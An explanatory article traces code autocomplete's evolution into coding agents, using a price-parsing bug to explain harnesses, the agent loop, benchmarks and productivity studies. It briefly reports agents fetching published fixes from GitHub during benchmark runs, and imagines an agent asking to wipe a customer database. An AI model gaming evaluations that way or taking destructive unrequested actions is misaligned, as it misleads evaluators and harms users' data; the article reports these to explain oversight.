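# Coding agents: how code autocomplete became software that edits files, runs tests and delegates to other agents

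## What a coding agent is, and the programming terms needed to follow it

A coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the bug in the checkout page", and works on it by reading a project's files, changing them and running the result. It pairs a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, with conventional software that carries out the model's instructions. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from its competitor OpenAI, are well-known examples.

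Autocomplete and chat assistants are older tools that use the same sort of model but do less with it. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code at the programmer's cursor, usually in gray, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. A chat assistant answers a question with a block of code, which the programmer copies and pastes into the right file. With either tool, the project changes only when a person accepts or pastes the code, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, the software developer Michael Lynch (2026) recalls copying code back and forth between a chat window and an editor until early 2025, and then watching his first agent edit the files directly and correct its own errors.

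*The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) covers 90 tools (58 commercial products and 32 academic prototypes) and identifies three periods: autocomplete in 2021 and 2022, chat in 2023 and 2024, and a move toward agents from 2024. GitHub Copilot opened the first period in 2021, although Tabnine had been completing code with a language model since 2019. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, led to the second. The agents that followed included Devin in March 2024, Claude Code in February 2025 and the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. By mid-2025, Copilot and two rival editors, Cursor and Windsurf, each offered agents while still offering autocomplete and chat.

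The survey covers only features, and Lau and Guo did not measure how well any tool worked. Marketing could be vague about those features, with one product's homepage promising an experience that "feels like literal magic", so they read technical documentation, watched outside users' videos and tried some of the tools themselves.

### A bug in an online shop

Suppose an online shop receives its prices as text and converts them to numbers with a function, which is a named piece of code that other code can call. Given the text "1,299.00", this function, `parse_price`, returns 1 instead of 1299, so the shop sells a $1,299 laptop for $1.

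The fault is realistic. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, has a built-in function called `parseFloat` that turns text into a number. According to MDN's *parseFloat()*, a reference page for web developers, the function reads from the start of the text until it reaches a character that cannot belong to a number, such as a comma, and ignores the rest. If the text begins with `1,`, the function returns 1, and no error message appears because 1 is a valid number.

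`parse_price` is in a 400-line file. Two other files call it, so changing what it returns affects them. The shop also has a test suite, a set of small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected result. One test might call `parse_price` with "45.50" and fail unless it returns 45.5.

With autocomplete, the programmer has to find the faulty line, put the cursor on it and perhaps begin typing the repair before the tool suggests the rest. With a chat assistant, the programmer pastes the function into the chat, copies the corrected version back into the file and runs the test suite by hand. The assistant has no information about the two calling files unless the programmer pastes them in too. With an agent, the programmer describes the bug and waits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the test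 suite, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

### How programmers record and check changes

The shop's programmers keep their code in a repository, which holds the project's files together with the record of their changes. Each saved change in that record is a commit, and GitHub, a site where programmers host repositories, stores with it who made the change and when. To see what a change does, programmers read a diff, a listing of the lines it removes and adds. A repair of `parse_price` could be as short as this:

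```diff
- return parseFloat(text);
+ return parseFloat(text.replaceAll(",", ""));
```

The line with the plus sign replaces the line with the minus sign. The new line deletes every comma before `parseFloat` reads the text.

People on a team seldom change the shared version of the code directly. They make their commits on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, and then open a pull request, which proposes the change to their colleagues. The colleagues can comment on it, approve it or ask for changes. If they accept it, someone merges the branch into the shared code. Many projects run their test suite automatically on every new commit.

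An agent does much of its work on a repository through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. The command `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `npm test` runs the test suite in many JavaScript projects. An agent with unrestricted use of shell commands can do whatever its user could do on that computer, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere.

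Researchers usually grade a coding agent's finished code with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. These can catch mistakes that a project's own tests miss. Suppose the agent fixing the shop's bug writes `replace` where the diff above has `replaceAll`. In JavaScript, `replace` used this way removes only the first comma. The text "1,299.00" now correctly gives 1299, and every test in the shop's own suite may pass. But "1,299,000.00" also gives 1299, because `parseFloat` stops at the remaining comma. A hidden test with a price above a million would expose the mistake.

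### The model and the harness

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. Developers train a model on a very large body of writing, including code, until it predicts the next token well. A model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, and this limit is its context window. The window has to hold the model's output as well as its input, as the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

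The size of the context window limits what a tool can attempt. If the lines in the shop's 400-line file average 35 characters, the file comes to roughly 4,000 tokens. According to Lau and Guo, the model behind the first ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, so this file would have left almost no room for an answer. Windows are much larger now. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for several current models, or about 2,500 pages at the company's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. A large company's code still does not fit, so something has to select which parts go in.

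That is one job of the harness, the program around the model. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Another job is to carry out the actions the model requests. A model on its own returns only text, so it can write the command `npm test` but can't run it. The harness runs the command and sends the result back to the model, which then produces its next request. The harness also supplies standing instructions, shortens the conversation when it grows too long and enforces the rules about which actions need a human's permission.

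Many researchers call the harness a "scaffold". Lynch calls the harness the agent, and compares the model to a brain and the agent to a body. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) defines the agent as the model and the harness together. This definition is more useful because neither the model nor the harness can repair `parse_price` alone.

Harnesses differ a good deal in how much they add. The harness mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, the shell, and stops when the conversation outgrows the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source product, add separate tools for searching and editing files, send long instructions with every step and condense the conversation automatically. Vendors advertise gains from this kind of engineering. Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness changes a model's score more than running the same harness twice. They ran seven models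 in all three harnesses and repeated many of the runs. They mainly used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real open-source projects. They blocked the agents' internet access because, in early runs with web access, two families of models had fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

The table below gives the scores of three of the seven models on the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators judged would take a person more than an hour. When a cell has several numbers, each comes from a separate run.

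| Tasks solved out of 45 (Liu and Han) | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

In the table, the choice of model changes the score far more than the choice of harness. No harness led consistently across all seven models, and changing the harness altered the outcome of a median 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning them with nothing changed. The harness mattered more in some pairings. With the DeepSeek model in the table, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 percentage points. But on a larger set of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, whose responses often broke off at a length limit, OpenCode fell 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses.

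Other measurements are mostly consistent with this. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common assumption that a model does best in its own vendor's harness. On 80 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. With so few tasks, either type of harness could still be several points better. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark paper, attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. The model's share is probably low partly because only three models were tested, and a range as wide as the one in the table would likely raise it.

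The harness has a much larger effect on cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With one of the models, a harness called Goose solved 48% of the tasks and used about 28,000 tokens per solved task. OpenCode solved 50% and used about 1.15 million per solved task, about 40 times as many. Liu and Han found smaller gaps, from under 10% to three or four times, but they compared prices rather than token counts and did not include Goose. Using more tokens does not reliably improve the score. Vats and Golev cite an earlier result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness with 257 million input tokens and 57.8% in another with 4 million.

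One experiment does show that the harness can have a large effect on ability. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the model fixed and changed only how the harness handled the context window as it filled. The modified harness shortened old results and intervened when the work stalled, and complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. But the window was only 20,480 tokens, about a fiftieth of the largest that Anthropic now lists. The harness probably matters most when space in the window is tight, which can still happen with a large repository or a long task. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a leaderboard that names only the model omits most of what determines the cost.

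### Approving actions and reviewing code

A human can oversee a coding agent while it works and after the code is finished. While the agent works, the harness can pause before an action and show a permission prompt, which lets the human allow or refuse the action. In Claude Code's manual mode, this prompt appears before file edits and shell commands; under an auto-approve setting, actions run without it. When the code is finished, someone can do a code review, which means reading the diff and deciding whether to merge it. Reviewing a pull request works much the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

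Approving actions before they run and reviewing the diff afterwards guard against different failures. Suppose the agent repairing `parse_price` asks to run a command that would wipe the shop's customer database in order to load some test data. The human can prevent the damage only by refusing the command. The diff would show the two-line repair but not the deletion, and Claude Code's undo function couldn't restore the database because Anthropic limits it to changes in files. Now suppose the agent asks to read a file, edit it and run the tests. The human approves each harmless step, and the agent finishes with the version that removes only the first comma. To catch that mistake, a reviewer has to read the line and think of a price above a million.

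The boundary is slightly less clear for file edits. Some editors show the diff of each edit before applying it, which Lau and Guo compare to a code review. But the person approving the edit sees one piece of an unfinished change, possibly before any test has run, while a reviewer sees the whole change and may be a colleague who never watched the agent work.

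## Code autocomplete: suggesting the next lines at the cursor

Code completion is older than language models, and early versions relied on the rules of the programming language. Every value in a program has a type, such as text or number, and each type has its own functions, called methods. When a programmer typed the name of a value followed by a dot, the editor looked up the value's type and listed every method available for it. The list saved typing and prevented misspelled names, but it could be very long.

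*Learning from Examples to Improve Code Completion Systems* (Bruch, Monperrus and Mezini, 2009) gives an example from Eclipse, an editor widely used for Java. Eclipse listed more than 160 methods for a text box, in alphabetical order. In Eclipse's own code, which runs to several million lines, programmers typically called no more than five of them on a text box.

Their alternative system learned from existing code. It recorded which methods the programmer had already called on the text box and which part of the program the cursor was in. It then searched a collection of example code for the most similar cases and counted how often each other method appeared in them. If two of the three closest examples also set the text and one set the font, the system gave the method for setting the text a likelihood of 67% and the one for setting the font 33%. It listed only methods whose likelihood was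 above a threshold.

The test removed half the method calls from each of about 27,000 pieces of real code and checked whether the system could recover them. Eclipse's list always included the missing calls, but 99% of its entries were irrelevant. The new system found 72% of the missing calls, and 82% of its proposals were correct. A simpler version that ranked methods by overall popularity got only about a third of its proposals right, so most of the gain came from using the surrounding code.

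This system could rank existing methods but couldn't write a new line, and Monperrus later said that it remained an academic prototype. Language models can produce any text, including new lines of code. The Next Web reported that Jacob Jackson built the completion tool TabNine on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it on more than 2 million files from GitHub. Jackson describes it as the first widely deployed completion tool to use deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

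GitHub Copilot followed on June 29, 2021, as an add-on to Microsoft's editor VS Code. Only a small group of testers had it at first (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021), and GitHub opened it to everyone a year later. Copilot ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.) Copilot could suggest an entire function from a comment describing it. According to Lau and Guo, it had more than a million paying users within two years.

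### How a suggestion is made

Copilot requests a suggestion when the programmer pauses. Software in the editor first assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. GitHub (2023) reported that models fast enough for autocomplete could take about 6,000 characters. At 35 characters per line, that is about 170 lines, less than half of the shop's 400-line file, so the software has to choose what to include.

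The first version of Copilot used only the file the programmer was editing. GitHub then added passages from other open files when they resembled the code around the cursor, and found that even a poor match worked better than none. With this change, users accepted 5% more suggestions.

Early prompts also left out everything after the cursor. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it had no obvious way to use the later code. That code can be very informative, as in this unfinished version of `parse_price`, where the vertical bar marks the cursor:

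```js
function parse_price(text) {
  |
  return parseFloat(cleaned);
}
```

Many lines could plausibly follow the first one, but the line after the cursor uses `cleaned`, which nothing has defined yet. So the missing line almost certainly defines it, perhaps as `const cleaned = text.replaceAll(",", "");`.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, solved this by rearranging the training data without changing the model's design. They cut a document at two random points into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle to the last position, and put a special marker token in front of each piece. The model still learns to predict one token after another, but when it reaches the middle, its input already contains the beginning and the end. When a programmer uses the finished model, the editor sends the code before the cursor, the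 code after it, and the marker for the middle. The model then writes the missing piece and produces a stop token where the piece should join the code that follows.

Training on rearranged documents could have made models worse at ordinary writing from left to right. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, once with half the documents rearranged and once with none, and found no loss. Adding the skill to an already trained model took much more computation. According to GitHub, the method led to a 10% increase in the share of Copilot completions that users accepted.

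A suggestion has to arrive in a fraction of a second, because the programmer may start typing again at any moment, and a suggestion written for the old text is then often useless. A larger prompt generally takes longer to process, so prompt size mattered a lot.

The suggestion then appears in gray. In the 2022 version of Copilot, users could accept it with Tab, type past it, dismiss it with Escape or browse up to three alternatives (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2022).

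### HumanEval: measuring whether the code works

OpenAI's researchers measured how often Codex wrote working code by running the programs it produced. Another common approach was to score how closely a program's text matched a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed that these scores could mislead, since programs that didn't work often scored higher than programs that did.

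Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems. Each gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest, and it solves the problem only if the function passes every test. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on code from 54 million public repositories, which contained solutions to many published exercises.

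GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none of the problems. The table gives the results for four other models. GPT-J was a freely available model whose training data included some code, and Codex-S was a version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions.

| HumanEval problems solved (Chen and colleagues) | One attempt | At least one of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
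| TabNine (largest free model) | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The two columns are examples of a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. Making exactly *k* attempts at each problem would give a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of attempts, *n*, counted the correct ones, *c*, and calculated:

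pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The denominator counts all possible sets of *k* attempts, and the numerator counts the sets with no correct attempt. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the share of sets with at least one correct attempt.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. Seven of the 10 attempts are wrong, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 possible sets of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 from the 30% success rate, as 1 − 0.7⁵, is biased; here it gives 0.83. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

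A high pass@100 is useful only if something can pick out the attempt that works. With Codex-S, picking an attempt that passed the tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Picking the one with the highest average probability per token, according to the model, solved 44.5%. Chen and colleagues point out that autocomplete usually has to rely on the second method, because a function the programmer is still writing rarely has tests.

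HumanEval also covers only the kind of task that suits autocomplete best, a short function with a complete description and no connection to other files. Codex still had trouble on these tasks when the description involved a long chain of operations. The scores are weak evidence of whether a model could repair a bug in a large project.

### Early studies of Copilot users

In the best-known early experiment, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript and was paid more for finishing sooner, from $160 for taking under half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those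 without it.

GitHub advertised the result as coding "up to 55% faster", but the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, which is too wide to support a precise number. Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey, and the averages leave out those who never finished. The task was also unusually favorable, because the server did not have to handle a real network connection and the programmers started from a template with 12 tests they could see. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code and cautioned that the benefit might differ on other tasks. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub and a third at its owner, Microsoft.

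Later studies found smaller effects. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomized trial inside a large company, found that developers with AI tools were about 21% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, found that every study of a broader group of programmers measured a smaller gain than GitHub's. The gain in the largest field experiment, which covered three organizations, was roughly half of GitHub's. Developers probably do typical work faster with AI, but by less than GitHub found, at least with the tools of that period.

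The time programmers spend checking suggestions offsets part of the gain. Mozannar and colleagues recorded 21 programmers working on short tasks with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Each participant then watched the recording and labeled what they had been doing at every moment. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new functionality took 14% and waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. Activities specific to Copilot, which also included editing suggestions and writing comments to steer the model, took up about half of the average session.

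The study had no comparison group without Copilot, and programmers also have to check code they write themselves, so these figures do not show that Copilot wasted time. Eleven of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, and practice might have changed how they divided their time. But counting keystrokes saved would have missed much of the work, because participants accepted only 34% of the suggestions they saw and had to spend at least a moment on many of the others.

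### What autocomplete can do for `parse_price`

When the programmer puts the cursor right after `text` in the faulty line `return parseFloat(text);`, a model trained to fill gaps can suggest `.replaceAll(",", "")`. A comment above the line, such as `// prices may contain commas`, makes that suggestion more likely.

Autocomplete can't do the rest of the job. The two files that call `parse_price` can enter the prompt if the programmer has them open, but the model can't request a search for them or run the test suite. If it proposes `replace` and leaves the second comma in "1,299,000.00", it receives no error, because its work ends when the gray text appears. The next suggestion starts from a new prompt, which contains the mistake as ordinary code. The agent loop later added a way to return the results of an action to the model.

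### Predicting the next edit

Completion at the cursor is also limited to inserting text. This works well for new code, but *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions*, from the research group GitHub Next, points out that changing existing code usually takes a series of additions and deletions in different places. If the shop's programmer gives `parse_price` a second input for the currency, every line that calls the function may need to change too.

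Next-edit prediction tries to suggest the changes a programmer will make next. An early research system, *Overwatch* (2022), learned common sequences of edits from records of past edits. For example, when a programmer added a property to a type of object, it could suggest adding the matching input to the code that creates those objects. Newer tools use language models and include the programmer's recent edits in the prompt, since these are often the best clue to the next edit.

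Predicting the next edit involves working out where it belongs and what it should be. *NES* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a system that used a separate model for each task and responded in under 250 milliseconds. It chose the right location 75.6% of the time, but its edit exactly matched the expected one only 27.7% of the time. Exact matching is a strict measure because it counts an equally good edit with different wording as a failure.

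Copilot used to divide the work among three models, one for completion, one for edits within a few lines of the cursor and one for edits farther away. The editor called them in a fixed order, starting with completion, and a single suggestion could take up to four calls. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, describes one model that replaces all three. It outputs a list of small diffs, each labeled with a file and a line number. In one example, a programmer begins to rename a function's input from `fish` to `food`. The model completes the new name at the cursor, changes two later lines in the same file and corrects a call in another file. The editor stores the later edits and shows each one as soon as the programmer accepts the one before it, without calling the model again.

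This brings autocomplete closer to an agent, but it still can't run anything. The prompt contains the current file and recently viewed code, so the model would probably also miss a call to `parse_price` in a file the programmer hasn't opened.

A tool that can suggest changes anywhere can also interrupt more often. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) notes that pauses and new lines trigger its predictions, although the programmer may not want a related edit at every pause. Microsoft's model can return an empty answer when no edit seems useful. When Microsoft tested the full replacement on Copilot users, they dismissed about 10% fewer suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate experiment that kept the same model and only stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals fell by 22%. How the editor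 presents suggestions may therefore matter as much as the model.

Completion at the cursor is still the more common case, accounting for more than 70% of opportunities for an edit in Microsoft's data. GitHub's *The road to better completions* calls it the most widely used Copilot feature.

Neither kind of suggestion changes the code until the programmer presses a key. For an edit away from the cursor, the programmer presses Tab once to go to the location and again to accept the change (GitHub, 2025). *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) explains that if the location is off the screen or in another file, the editor offers to jump there first so that the programmer can look at the change before accepting it.

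Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers in their study sometimes accepted Copilot's suggestions before checking them, planning to do so afterwards. They did this either to see the code in the editor's normal colors or to find out what Copilot would suggest next. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

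## The agent loop: how a model moved from suggesting code to taking actions

Where autocomplete calls the model once for each suggestion, the harness of a coding agent calls it again and again, each time with the results of the actions so far. This cycle is the agent loop:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request

repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
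    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = carry out the call
        add result to history
    if steps or spending exceed the limit:
        stop
```

A tool call is a structured request for one action. The harness gives the model a description of each tool and the inputs it needs, and the model's reply can then name a tool and fill in those inputs. To run the shop's tests, a model might return this:

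```json
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "npm test"}}
```

The loop normally ends when the model replies with ordinary text and no tool call. The text may be a report that the work is finished or, as Bolin notes, a question for the user. Developers can also set a limit on steps or spending. Anthropic recommends a budget because an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

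### The loop on `parse_price`

Suppose the programmer types, "The $1,299 laptop is selling for $1. Please fix it." The run might go as follows:

1. The model requests a search for the word "price". The harness returns the matching lines, which include the definition of `parse_price` and the two files that call it.
2. The model requests the file with the definition and receives its 400 lines, including `return parseFloat(text);`.
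3. The model requests a command that runs `parse_price` on "1,299.00". The result is 1, which confirms the cause.
4. The model requests the two calling files. Neither depends on the faulty result.
5. The model requests an edit that removes the commas before the conversion, and the harness changes the file.
6. The model requests the test suite, and every test passes.
7. The model replies with a short description of the repair and no tool call, so the loop ends.

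Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the command in step 3 had returned 1299, the model could have turned to the checkout page instead. It could also have requested both calling files in a single reply. Claude Code can read several files at once, but it makes edits and runs shell commands one at a time so that they don't conflict.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex sends the whole history every time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-step run produces a history of 50,000 tokens but sends 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1,275,000 tokens in total. Codex adds new material only at the end, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse their earlier computation for the unchanged part. According to Bolin, the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the history rather than its square. An early version of Codex sometimes listed the same tools in a different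 order, which prevented this reuse and made the servers process the history again.

### Reasoning between actions

Before 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. A model could write out its reasoning before answering a question, but it couldn't look anything up along the way. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between actions and "thoughts", or short passages of reasoning. A thought becomes part of the conversation history, where it can help the model choose the next action, but it changes nothing outside the conversation.

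"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested its method on PaLM, a Google model, by putting a few handwritten examples in the prompt. In one test, the model had to check factual claims. With ReAct, which combines reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia, it judged 60.9% of the claims correctly, compared with 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On questions that required facts from several pages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly better than actions alone but worse than reasoning alone, which scored 29.4%.

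But in a sample of wrong answers to those questions, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. ReAct failed more often through faulty reasoning, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains. It attributes them to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and its experiments found no benefit from mixing reasoning with actions. This is a good reason to doubt ReAct as a prompting technique, but it matters less for current coding agents, because their developers train the models to use tools and don't rely on a few examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found early evidence that training would help. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four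 methods when they only prompted the model, and the best after they trained it on 3,000 successful runs.

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Models without this kind of training often make poor agents. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they may fail to use tools effectively or repeat the same actions endlessly. Training on recorded runs helps, but the model then mostly learns to imitate those runs.

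In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) points out that programming suits this method because tests can supply the score automatically. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training with 16 tasks per batch and 64 attempts at each task. The model made these attempts inside OpenHands, an open-source harness, so it practiced the whole loop of searching, editing and testing.

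Such training needs a large supply of tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers used agents to turn past repository changes into new tasks. Each task included a description of the problem, a working copy of the repository, a reference solution and a program to check the result. Other agents then inspected these programs and ran candidate solutions against them, since a faulty check would reward the wrong behavior.

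Cursor trained its model Composer 2 in the same harness that its customers use. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward covered the code's style as well as its correctness. Cursor also had to watch for unwanted habits, and sometimes added new rewards to correct them. At one point, for example, the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments.

Another part of the reward discouraged unnecessary work. Cursor combined the number of tokens, tool calls and steps into one measure of effort, *x*, and subtracted a penalty:

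C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants *k* and *q* set how quickly the penalty levels off. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, raising the effort from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, and so does raising it from 99 to 120. The same amount of extra work therefore adds more to the penalty on a short task, where a user would notice the delay, than on a long one.

Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both its model's average score and the model's chance of solving a task at least once in many attempts, on tasks kept out of training. Some researchers argue that such training mainly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach, in which case the second measure should barely change. Cursor's result is evidence that the training can extend what a model is able to solve, although it comes from one company's tests of its own model.

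### SWE-bench and its first scores

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a harder benchmark than HumanEval, from GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

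The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the repair. Its change must make the failing tests pass, and a median of 51 additional tests check that it doesn't break the project's existing behavior. The average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human repair added or removed about 33 lines. At roughly 10 tokens per line, a repository that size would take up more than 4 million tokens, several times the largest context window that Anthropic lists.

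The first models tested on SWE-bench worked without a loop. A keyword search picked out some files, and the model had to write the repair in one reply, with no way to run it and correct it. The best of them, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, partly because the search, with room for 27,000 tokens of code, missed every relevant file in almost half of them. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the files that the human repair had changed, Claude 2 still solved only 4.8%. When they cut those files down to the code around the changed lines, it solved 5.9%.

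### SWE-agent: tools designed for a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) put a model in a loop and gave it tools for searching, viewing and editing files. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with the previous best of 3.8%.

A comparison on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 mostly simpler tasks, separates the effect of the loop from that of the tools. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of these tasks in one reply with keyword search, 11% in a loop with only the shell, and 18% with SWE-agent's tools. The loop alone accounted for more than half of the gain. With only the shell, the loop also raised the cost per solved task from $0.13 to $1.46.

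Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Share of 300 tasks solved (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No search tool | 15.7% |
| Search tool shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No editing tool | 10.3% |
| No check for syntax errors in edits | 15.0% |
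| History keeps all old results in full | 15.0% |

The model did worse with a search tool that showed one result at a time than with no search tool. People often search this way in an editor and stop when they find what they need, but the model tended to go through every result until it used up its budget or its context window. The standard tool listed up to 50 results together, with an instruction to narrow the search if there were more. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since three percentage points is only nine tasks.

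Tool design probably matters less with stronger models, since the shell-only harness in Liu and Han's 2026 tests often did about as well as the other two.

Scores rose quickly after SWE-agent. The University of Virginia's *Historical Foundations*, a set of lecture notes, puts the leading agents at around 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024. Part of the rise comes from the switch to Verified, which leaves out many of the original benchmark's unclear or faulty tasks.

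### Agentless: the case for a fixed sequence of steps

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether the model should choose its own actions at all. It argued that the models of the time used complicated tools badly and had trouble ignoring misleading results, so one wrong step could affect all the later ones. A run could take 30 or 40 steps.

Agentless follows the same three stages on every task. It prompts the model at each stage, but the model never chooses the next step. The system first locates the bug, narrowing its search from files to functions to individual lines. It then generates 40 possible repairs. Finally, it runs the project's existing tests and a new test that reproduces the bug, discards the repairs that do worst, and picks the most common of the rest.

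On SWE-bench Lite, Agentless solved 32% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, using the same model, GPT-4o, solved 18.3% at $2.53 per task. No open-source agent did better than Agentless, but eight commercial systems did, and the best solved 43%. Agentless had a clear advantage over SWE-agent in being able to choose from 40 repairs, while SWE-agent submitted only one. But it also cost less, so a fixed sequence of steps was a sensible choice in mid-2024. OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding results of GPT-4o and o1.

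Researchers later improved the fixed sequence by training models for it. Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi-Dev to locate bugs, write repairs and write tests as separate skills. In September 2025 it solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a fixed sequence. This score also depended on choosing among 40 repairs per task. With one repair and one test, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0%. After further training on 5,000 recorded agent runs, it solved 48.6% in a loop with one attempt per task.

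The fixed sequence is easier to train because each stage can have its own score. An agent may take a hundred steps and receive a score only at the end, which does little to show which steps were good. But the fixed sequence adapts poorly when a repair needs several rounds of changes. The strongest models had already passed Kimi-Dev's score by then, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists GPT-5 at 74.9%. GPT-5 was also a stronger model in general, so this gap doesn't show how much the loop contributed. Agentless avoided a real weakness in the agents of 2024, but better training has since removed much of that weakness.

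### Why long runs fail

Small error rates compound over a long run. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent can't correct a mistake, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step run succeeds about 60% of the time, and the chance falls below half at 69 steps.

By the same formula, an improvement that looks minor on a test of single steps can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps at which the success rate for the whole task falls to *s* as ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), where *p* is the success rate per step. For a whole-task success rate of one half, raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% extends the run from 69 steps to 693.

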